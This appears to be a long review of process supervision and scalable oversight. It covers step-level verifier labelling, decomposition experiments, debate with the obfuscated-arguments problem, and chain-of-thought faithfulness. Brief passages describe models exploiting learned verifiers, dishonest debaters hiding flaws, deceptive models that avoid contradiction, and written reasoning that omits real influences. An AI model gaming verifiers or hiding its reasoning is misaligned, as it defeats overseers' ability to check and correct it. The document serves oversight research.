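Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2022 results to the scale of supervision. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and only larger amounts of process supervision did better.

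### Labels from sampled continuations

The most widely used machine-made labels come from a method that *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced to avoid human annotation altogether. It needs only problems with known answers:

1. A model writes a solution, which a program splits into steps.
2. Starting from the end of each step, a model finishes the solution several times.
3. The program counts how many of these continuations reach the right answer.
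4. The label is either the share that succeeded or a simple yes or no, where one success is enough for a yes.

Reinforcement learning with rewards from a verifier trained this way raised the open model Mistral-7B's score from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the verifier to choose among the model's solutions raised the scores to 89.1% and 43.5%.

However, the labels measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong, but each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, by luck or by correcting the mistake. At least one of eight continuations will succeed 57% of the time, and the wrong step will be labeled correct. Conversely, if continuations from a correct step on a hard problem succeed only 5% of the time, all eight will fail 66% of the time, and the correct step will be labeled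 wrong. Using more continuations would make the second error rarer but the first more common.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Qwen found that their verifiers got worse when they required more successes to label a step correct. Several members of the team also helped build ProcessBench.

How steps are labeled also affects how their scores should be combined. If a verifier gives each of a solution's five steps a 70% chance of leading to the right answer, the product is only 17%, even though the solution will probably succeed by the verifier's own estimates. Each score already accounts for the remaining steps, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty five times. Zhang and colleagues got better results from the last score alone when the labels estimated this chance, and from the product or the minimum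 when the labels came from people or a model acting as judge.

### A model as judge

Zhang and colleagues trained four verifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter model, using labels from different sources. Two of the verifiers used the same 860,000 solutions, but one used labels based on eight continuations from each step, and the other used a larger Qwen model's judgment of each step. The first five columns score how well each verifier finds the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The score, again called F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. The last column gives the share of problems answered correctly, averaged over seven other test sets, when the verifier chooses among eight solutions.

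| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | **56.5** | 64.9 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Continuations, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | **65.9** |
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

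Training on human labels worked best for finding errors, even though the human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, was the smallest. The advantage was greatest on olympiad problems, although PRM800K contains only MATH problems. Part of the advantage may come from the test, ProcessBench, because people also wrote its labels and a verifier trained on human labels has probably picked up some of the same conventions.

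In the last column, the human labels look slightly worse than two of the machine-made sets. The differences are small, and none of the four verifiers beat a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust this measure. It counts only final answers, so a verifier can lose points for correctly rejecting a flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

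ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. According to totals calculated from the published results, the verifier trained on human labels found the first error in about a third of them, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it in fewer than 4%. Several other public verifiers gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had drifted towards scoring answers.

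The Qwen team combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge located the same first error. This discarded about 60% of the 860,000 examples, but a verifier trained on the rest was about as good as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. Scaled up, the method produced a 7-billion-parameter verifier that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for training on human labels. The 72-billion-parameter judge that had helped to label its data scored 61.2 when prompted to do the task itself. The two methods tend to make different mistakes, so requiring them to agree presumably removed many of the mistakes each would have made alone.

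That doesn't show that machine labels are better than human labels on the same solutions. The Qwen data covers about 500,000 problems, compared with 12,000 in PRM800K, and nobody had people label the Qwen solutions. The new verifier still missed the error in about 44% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and a larger version missed it in about a third.

A judge can also work from a reference solution, as DeepMind's annotators did. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) had a model match each solution step to the relevant steps of a reference, explain the match and then label the step. Several reference steps can match one solution step, so the solution's steps can be coarser than the reference's. When a verifier chose among 20 solutions, using step labels instead of outcome labels raised accuracy modestly, from 79.7% to 80.0% on GSM8K and from 33.4% to 34.9% on MuSiQue. On MATH,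 both kinds of verifier did worse than majority voting unless combined with it.

### Labels from a proof checker

Continuations can't label proof steps, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a key. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead took its labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. For each theorem, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered English sentences, each paired with a formal version of the same step. The model never saw Lean's output, because it might then have fixed the mistakes that the researchers wanted to label. Lean checked the formal steps in order, and the researchers labeled the first failed step and every later step incorrect, as under DeepMind's rule.

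A formal step can fail because of a syntax error even when the mathematics is correct. In another call, a model therefore read the error message, tried once to fix any syntax error, and classified the remaining failures. The resulting dataset has 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs, and none of the labels came from people.

The positive labels seem much more reliable than the negative ones. In a blind audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that usually came from the formal language. Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two most common kinds they kept. Human annotators, by contrast, tend to miss subtle errors more often than they invent them.

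This is partly a difference in standards. Lean requires a justification for everything, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. A true statement that lacks a justification can therefore be labeled wrong in one dataset and right in the other.

In one proof in the LeanPRM test set, the label seems to put the error at the wrong step. The theorem is that among any 1,985 distinct whole numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Step 5 repeatedly removes pairs whose product is a square, on the grounds that such a pair exists as long as more than 512 numbers remain. Lean rejected the formal version of this step, and the label is "unjustified assumption", but the step looks sound in ordinary English. The gap seems to be in step 6, which counts square roots as if every pair had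 a different one, even though 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their first objection at step 6, and the benchmark marks them wrong.

For training, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had the verifier write out its reasoning and then label every step. If R_c is the share of correct steps that it labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, its reward on a flawed proof is:

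reward = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 (if its verdict on the whole proof is right)

Because the first term multiplies the two shares, a verifier that calls every step correct scores zero on that term. If the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong, a verifier that flags only the sixth scores 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.

The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model on these labels and another on PRM800K, using the same method and number of updates. The table also includes results for Claude Fable 5.1, which was only prompted. Each test has its own measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

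| Test | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1, prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeanPRM's own test | 60.3 | **74.7** | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 63.1 | **72.8** | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 57.0 | **66.4** | 85.4 |
| PRMBench | 43.3 | **47.4** | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | **83.0** | 74.9 | 84.7 |

The Lean labels did better on four of the five tests, but they come from long proofs, while PRM800K covers shorter problems with a final answer. As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge, the gain may be due as much to the type of solution as to the labels. The verifier trained on PRM800K was far too lenient with olympiad proofs, accepting 79% of them when human graders had given full marks to about 30%. On ProcessBench, whose problems and conventions resemble PRM800K's, training on the human labels brought a very small model to within two points of Claude Fable 5.1.

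Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two standards for missing justifications explains most of the ProcessBench gap. Across successive versions of a related verifier, the number of steps flagged earlier than in the official label rose from 158 to 236 to 379. This rise is consistent with their explanation, but nobody has checked whether the early flags fall on true statements that lack justification.

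### Search steps and reasoning steps

Verifiers trained on mathematics transfer poorly to questions that require looking things up. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) had a model with a search tool attempt the same questions up to 128 times and used different verifiers to choose among the attempts. With the Qwen team's mathematical verifier, the chosen answers got worse as the number of attempts grew, and often ended up worse than a majority vote. The verifier checks whether the reasoning is coherent, but not whether the retrieved documents support it. A larger pool contains more fluent but wrong attempts, which the verifier then selects.

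Kim and colleagues therefore trained their own verifier. QwQ-32B, an open model, labelled 109,664 steps as good or bad and gave a reason for each label. The verifier learned to write both the reason and the label. They kept the steps that came after an error, because a model that searches for the wrong thing can search again. When the verifier helped select training examples, a small model matched the official answer exactly on 34.5% of questions, compared with 32.7% without the verifier.

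They checked the labels in two ways. The research team labelled the steps of 50 attempts by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84%. Claude Opus 4.7 then relabelled 500 steps under the same rules:

| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving an answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Searching | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| All | 499 | 80.6% | 0.61 |

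One of the 500 had no valid label. The breakdown compares two models, so it doesn't show how well people would agree on each type. The 84% agreement with people could also vary similarly by type, but Kim and colleagues don't report that breakdown.

A kappa of 0.12 means the two models agreed on reasoning steps barely more than they would by chance. The rules count a reasoning step as good if it takes something useful from the documents or identifies what is still missing, and as bad otherwise. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how subjective it is to judge whether a thought adds anything useful. They also point out that answers and searches matter most to their verifier, which is fair for their purposes because only 0.5% of the training steps are reasoning steps. But an overseer would need step labels most for reasoning, since they can check an answer against a key and a search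 against its results. The overall kappa of 0.61 doesn't show how weak the reasoning labels are.

### DeepSeek's objection

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its report on R1, a model that learned to reason mainly from rewards for right answers. The report listed process reward models among the approaches that had not worked, for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Finally, a model under training learns to exploit a learned verifier, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek said these verifiers can rank finished solutions and guide a search, but judged that they weren't worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

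The evidence from 2022 is consistent with this. When Uesato and colleagues used their verifiers to supply rewards, step labels gave no advantage over outcome labels, with 12.9% of answers wrong using step labels and 12.7% using outcome labels.

Later work has answered part of the objection. Xiong and colleagues' rules for dividing solutions give a workable definition of a step, at least in mathematics. Requiring two labelling methods to agree, or using a proof checker, makes large numbers of labels affordable. The third reason has held up best. Kim and colleagues saw a decline with larger pools when they were only selecting among attempts, and training a model against a verifier puts much more pressure on the verifier's weaknesses.

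Rewarding only final answers has a weakness of its own, which Gan and colleagues point out. In the training method that R1 made popular, a model attempts a problem several times, and the update depends on how each attempt's reward *r* compares with the others:

advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are the same, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. A verifier that scores steps can still give a nearly complete solution a higher score than a hopeless one. This matters most on the hardest problems, where verifiers have also been least accurate.

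DeepSeek returned to supervising reasoning in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs. Experts scored whole proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. A verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score, and a further check tested whether the listed problems were real. The verifier then supplied the rewards for training the proof-writing model. Judging whole proofs avoids the difficulty of defining a step, because the verifier can describe an error wherever it occurs. DeepSeek needed experts at the start to show what counts as rigorous, but in the last rounds labels from many automatic checks replaced their scores entirely.

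### When the model is more accurate than the labeller

Experts' gold labels become less reliable once a model makes fewer mistakes than the experts do. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics to *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right.

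Astra's first score was lower because several more of its answers disagreed with the key. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had written the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra. A verifier trained on the original key would have learned to reject correct work on some of the hardest problems in the training set.

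The test compares only final answers, so it doesn't show how often the experts would have mislabelled individual steps. They probably would have mislabelled some, since a wrong solution contains a wrong step that its author believed. Chandra and colleagues describe re-examining only the answers that differed from the key, so if Astra and an expert made the same mistake, their shared answer would have passed as correct.

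A person who labels steps less accurately than a model can still help find the model's mistakes. Suppose that the model mislabels 2% of steps and the person mislabels 10%, independently. In 1,000 steps they will disagree about 116, and the model will be right about 98 of those. Treating the person's labels as correct would therefore make the data considerably worse. But the other 18 disagreements include nearly all of the model's 20 mistakes, so someone who re-examines the 116 can find them without rereading the other 884 steps. This works only if somebody can settle the disagreements, as the physicists could, and only if the person and the model make different mistakes, which they won't if the person labels with the model's help.

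Models may make too many of the same mistakes to check one another well. On LeanPRM's test set, four commercial models from two companies all mislabelled the same 26 of 200 proofs. Many of these disagreements with the test set's labels come from Lean's conventions, but the overlap suggests that a second model catches fewer additional errors than its accuracy alone would imply.

People are also still needed to say what a problem means. Two of the physics problems left a convention unspecified, and Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept each reading the models had chosen. Even a better physicist could not have worked out which reading the question's author intended.

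## Experiments in which people oversee work piece by piece

Only a few experiments have tested whether people who judge work in pieces reach the right verdict on the whole, which labels and agreement figures can't show. The results are modest. People who saw one step of an argument did somewhat better than chance, and people who passed programming problems from one person to the next mostly failed to solve them. The most common cause of failure was that a piece of work left out something people needed to judge or continue it.

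| Experiment | What each person saw | Outcome | Main causes of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims about film reviews | one step of an argument, without the review | 69% of verdicts right at best | missing context, and steps that were still too complex |
| Programming relay | all the work so far, for ten minutes | 4 of 40 problems solved | work divided by the clock, not into subproblems |
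| Book summaries | one passage, or the summaries of several | about 1 summary in 20 scored 6 out of 7 | missing context, and errors that built up |
| Questions about research papers | every step, and the correct answer | accuracy rose by 17 to 40 points | a program that passed on the wrong paragraph |

### Judging an argument without the text

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

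The judges never saw the review. One judge might see a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimate how likely the subclaim was to be true. Another might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on three versions of each argument:

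| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judging the full arguments got nine more of the 49 claims right than rejecting every claim, which would have scored 51%. Even this gain is overstated, because the researchers chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. Two other settings they tried on the full arguments scored 59% and 55%. Adding subclaims to the quotations made no clear difference.

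Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. In the setting that worked best for full arguments, a step's result depended almost entirely on its most sceptical judge, and the step failed if that judge thought it less than about 23% likely. This rule gets stricter as more people judge each step, so the same cut-off wouldn't suit a larger pool.

As with verifiers, rejecting work for a single failed step gets harsher as the work gets longer. Ought hoped to eventually use arguments five levels deep, which would have about 150 steps instead of an average of 4.2. If judgements of steps were independent, judges would have to pass 99.4% of the steps in true claims' arguments, up from about 81%, to keep accepting 42% of true claims.

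To study the mistakes, the researchers used a middle pass mark, at which 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. They listed the causes of each mistake, often more than one. The last column groups these causes by where the fault seems to lie.

| Mistake | Cause | Claims | Source of the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claim passed | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 of 9 | judges |
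| False claim passed | A step was too complex | 8 of 9 | decomposition |
| False claim passed | Quotations were ambiguous or figurative | 3 of 9 | missing context |
| False claim passed | The claim was not clearly false | 3 of 9 | gold label |
| False claim passed | The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 of 9 | second expert |
| True claim failed | The author of the argument made a mistake | 8 of 12 | decomposition |
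| True claim failed | The evidence was too indirect for a small argument | 6 of 12 | decomposition and missing context |
| True claim failed | The claim was not clearly true | 5 of 12 | gold label |

These sources overlap. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, as details scattered through the review made clear (one character is a college graduate, for example). But a rebuttal could quote only about 200 characters of the review, which wasn't enough to show this, so judges who believed the claim were reasoning sensibly from what they had.

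Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but left out that the excitement was about the film's artistic take on history. The judges could have noticed this gap. The second expert could have explained it in one sentence, but was only allowed to quote the review, which contains nothing about what the argument left out.

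True claims failed for a similar reason. One review spends a paragraph on the indignities a film's heroine suffers. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does, so a few short quotations can't show it.

The experiment had other limits. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited a two-level argument. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, although the researchers tried to prevent this and excluded people who said it had affected them.

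### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The time was unevenly spread, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans didn't have anyone solve the same problems alone for comparison, so they conclude only that the relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

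Reading took up much of the time. One participant recalls opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes catching up. This participant made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest of the problem.

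In the longest relay, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem and failed, probably because of a bug in a single line of code. Finding the bug required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. Reviewers who check long work in short turns could miss errors in the same way, even if they are all competent and can see everything.

The relay is a fairly weak test of decomposition, though, because it divided the work by time. Players who wanted self-contained subproblems had to create them in the time left after reading. Ought's 2019 experiments instead used software that divided a task into a tree, and each person saw only one part.

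### Summaries of summaries

Judging a book summary normally requires reading the book. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* by training a version of GPT-3 on small parts of the task. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book.

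People supervised the model at each level by writing a summary themselves or choosing the better of two. They compared the result only with the text that the model had just summarised, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

To test the result, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and had two people read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average they still scored well below the human summaries. The raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries were better. However, they had all read the book, so this figure doesn't show how well judgements of the pieces predict a judgement of the whole.

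The quality of individual summaries seems to be a poor predictor of the quality of the whole-book summary. Whole-book summaries scored much lower than summaries at any single level, because errors at each level carry over into the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The summary called this a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance. A person checking the summary against that passage alone would probably have approved it, and would have been following the instructions correctly.

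The model did receive summaries of earlier parts of the book, but these don't help when a detail becomes important only later, as a clue in a mystery does. The final summary can also miss a slow build-up of resentment, because each sign of it is too minor to include in the summary of its passage. Even moving the boundaries between passages changed the final summaries noticeably.

A model trained with feedback on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on every level. People may therefore not have to check every part of a large task if the parts are alike. But book summaries are an unusually convenient case, since every subtask is to summarise some text and a simple program can divide the book. Current models can also read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it divided, though a person who hasn't read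 the book still might.

### Using correct answers to find the broken step

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used decomposition to repair a system whose mistakes they could already recognise. They worked at Ought on Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. Elicit picked the most relevant paragraph, then used a language model to answer from it. The developers compared its answers with human-written gold answers, traced each failure to a step, improved that step and tested again.

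The first task was to say whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. Elicit got 14 of 48 trials wrong, missing a placebo each time. In ten of these cases, the paragraph it picked contained no evidence of a placebo, and in the other four it contained only an incomplete mention. The second task was to report how well participants had kept to their treatment. Elicit often answered that the paper didn't mention this when it did, and all 51 of these mistakes came from picking the wrong paragraph.

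The model that wrote the answers also caused some of the errors. In another test, the developers supplied the right paragraphs for the second task, and accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. Missing context therefore explained about half of the errors. The remaining errors, in 23% of answers, came from how the model used the right text.

| Task | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
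| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The improved placebo check followed the developers' own reasoning. One part identified the trial's groups and checked whether any had received a placebo, while the other looked for evidence in every paragraph. The record of each run showed that almost all of the improvement came from the second part. The first part seemed just as sensible, so a reader who approved the plan in advance would have had no reason to suspect that it would contribute so little. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" also scored 94%, so the check's success is weak evidence that the task needed the human decomposition.

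Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answer, which an overseer lacks on a task that is too hard to judge. Without it, a person who repairs a step may make things worse. *VArify* (2026) describes a system that lets people inspect and edit the sub-questions and evidence behind answers about food science. A wrong edit can carry through to the new answer and confirm what the person already believed, and the system doesn't check the new answer against the edit.

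People can also look for mistakes by questioning a model. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), many of the participants who did well asked targeted questions until the model contradicted itself. They spent a median of seven minutes per question and had no outside sources. This method only works if the model's mistakes lead to contradictions that a person can find. A model that deceives competently, or that has a consistent set of false beliefs, might never contradict itself.

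### Flaws that nobody can find

More time and context would have helped with many of the failures so far. But they may not fix the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument is certainly wrong somewhere and nobody can find the wrong step.

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides which one won. In the recursive version, one debater divides a claim into subclaims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. For example, a dispute about a large change to a program might come down to which version of a library the company is running, which the judge can look up.

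Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as judges and debaters in *Debate update* (2020). They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution and thought the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

Prime numbers provide a clear example. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime and divides the argument into five subclaims:

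- It has no factor from 2 to 20.
- It has no factor from 21 to 40.
- It has no factor from 41 to 60.
- It has no factor from 61 to 80.
- It has no factor from 81 to 92. (A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 92.9.)

The last subclaim is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97, which is easy to check with a calculator. But if the number were the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each, no publicly known method could find the factors efficiently. A quick test would still show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters would know that one of the subclaims is false, but not which one.

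Suppose a false claim has ten subclaims, each of these has ten of its own, and each of those has ten more. Of the 1,000 claims at the bottom, one is false. Anyone who considers one of them without knowing where the flaw is should think it 99.9% likely to be true. A challenger who picks a subclaim at random at each level will reach the false one in only one debate out of 1,000, on average.

A judge who rejects long arguments because small doubts add up will also reject honest ones of the same length. If the 1,000 small claims were independent and each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true would be only 37%. The decomposition is at fault here, since the judges make no mistakes and nobody is withholding information, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either.

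### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. The first debater, called the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If a person judges that subclaim directly, the prover's reward is:

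reward = *d* × (*outcome* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability, and *outcome* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover sets *d* to 1 to challenge *p* as too low, −1 to challenge it as too high, or 0 to accept it as about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

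0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns zero on average. So a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't gain from having hidden it. At the start of the debate, the prover also earns a reward that depends on how much the estimator agrees with its main claim, but an estimator who knows there is a flaw will give that claim a low probability.

In a longer debate, a person judges only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the estimator's probabilities one level further down determine the outcome, so an estimator whose answers are inconsistent between levels loses to a prover who notices. The rewards grow from round to round so that an honest prover who catches the estimator late still comes out ahead.

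Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own on average against any dishonest prover without needing vastly more computation than the prover. The proof that an honest prover can win needs two further assumptions. The first is that the prover can correctly answer every sub-question in its own argument. The second is stability, which means that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

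chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. Every step of a proof has to hold, so a ten-step proof has a ρ of 10, since a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails.

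The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 debates for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10. When every one of ten subclaims has to hold, the method therefore needs about as many debates as challenging subclaims at random would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and save this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

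If an honest argument isn't stable, the prover loses even though the conclusion is true. That is the safer mistake, but it means an overseer would reject some correct work. In practice, each claim can also have only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure for constructing one requires the truth as an input, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which some of the researchers later corrected by changing the definition of stability. Nobody involved in the work has yet shown that people's arguments on real questions are stable enough, and the theory assumes that the human judgement in the last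 round is correct.

### Do people divide problems too badly for this to work?

Some alignment researchers think experience outside the laboratory already shows that intellectual work is hard to divide into independent pieces. Companies have long had strong financial reasons to divide work this way, and they still do it badly. Someone who needs a contract usually has to hire a lawyer, who knows the law but not exactly what the client wants. A client who was also an expert in contracts would probably end up with a better one. Engineers say that ten people can design a better product than one, but only if they constantly explain things to each other, because the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change the software.

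On this view, good intentions don't help much. Small companies whose staff all want the same thing still have trouble coordinating. A large tree of people answering each other's questions would tend to pass upwards whatever sounded most persuasive, even if everyone in it was honest. The sceptics accept that assembly lines and competitive markets divide some work very well. They object to relying on decomposition in general, because a single subproblem that nobody can divide may spoil the result.

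Defenders reply that copies of an AI model, unlike employees, don't compete for promotion, and that developers can work out a detailed procedure once and have every copy follow it. One prominent sceptic accepted the second point but thought researchers should first test such procedures on people. Defenders also say the relay was too harsh a test. At least one predicted beforehand that ten minutes would be much too short for the harder problems, and later said that half an hour each would have seemed more promising.

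The experiments support the sceptics more on solving problems than on checking solutions. The relay players had to invent the next step as well as understand the previous ones, and they usually failed. The people who compared book summaries only had to choose between two finished texts, and their choices improved the model. An overseer mostly checks solutions. Ought's judges worked without context by design, but an overseer can ask for it, for example by requesting the rest of the page when a quotation looks odd.

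How much that would help is still an open question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a study that would measure it, with three groups of people who judge the same claims in the same total time:

1. The first group reviews everything at once.
2. The second judges separate pieces with a fixed set of evidence for each.
3. The third judges separate pieces but can request more evidence.

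Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of decomposition, and comparing the last two would show the value of letting people ask for context. The study would count true claims people rejected as well as false ones they accepted, because reviewers who keep asking for evidence may simply become harder to convince.

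## Whether written steps show how a model reached its answer

People who label steps judge the text of a solution, but a correct step may have played no part in producing the answer. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that written steps often affect the answer, though much less on some easy problems. The tests also suggest that models often don't mention things that changed their answers. In one study, having a model answer sub-questions separately made its written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer, but made its answers somewhat less accurate. Researchers disagree about whether developers should reward models for steps that people approve of, because a model could learn to write better-looking steps without reasoning better.

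### Steps that the answer may not depend on

In the faulty solution to the boat problem, the written steps give 1.6 litres, but the final answer is 16, which is correct. The model therefore didn't get its answer from the calculation written just above it. If the steps had correctly reached 16 litres, an annotator would have marked every one correct, but the text alone couldn't have shown whether the model had used any of them.

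In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. GRACE's labels are instead about faithfulness to a set of documents. Reasoning can be unfaithful because the written steps don't affect the answer, or because something unwritten does. Researchers test for the first problem by altering steps and for the second by planting hints.

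There is some reason to expect written steps to be faithful on hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. A longer sequence has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. On easier problems the model doesn't need the text, and may write out steps only because training has made it likely to.

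### Altering a step

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes two tests of whether the written steps affect a model's answer. One cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer. The other replaces a sentence with a mistaken version, lets the model continue from there, and asks for the answer. If the answer seldom changes, the model probably wasn't relying on the steps.

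Jia and Mu (2026) used a version of the second test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They changed a step in a correct solution, for example from "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12", deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The model could use the 12 and get the question wrong, point out that the problem gives 3, not 7, or answer 8 without mentioning the changed step.

They tried this on questions that three small models had answered correctly. The table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks.

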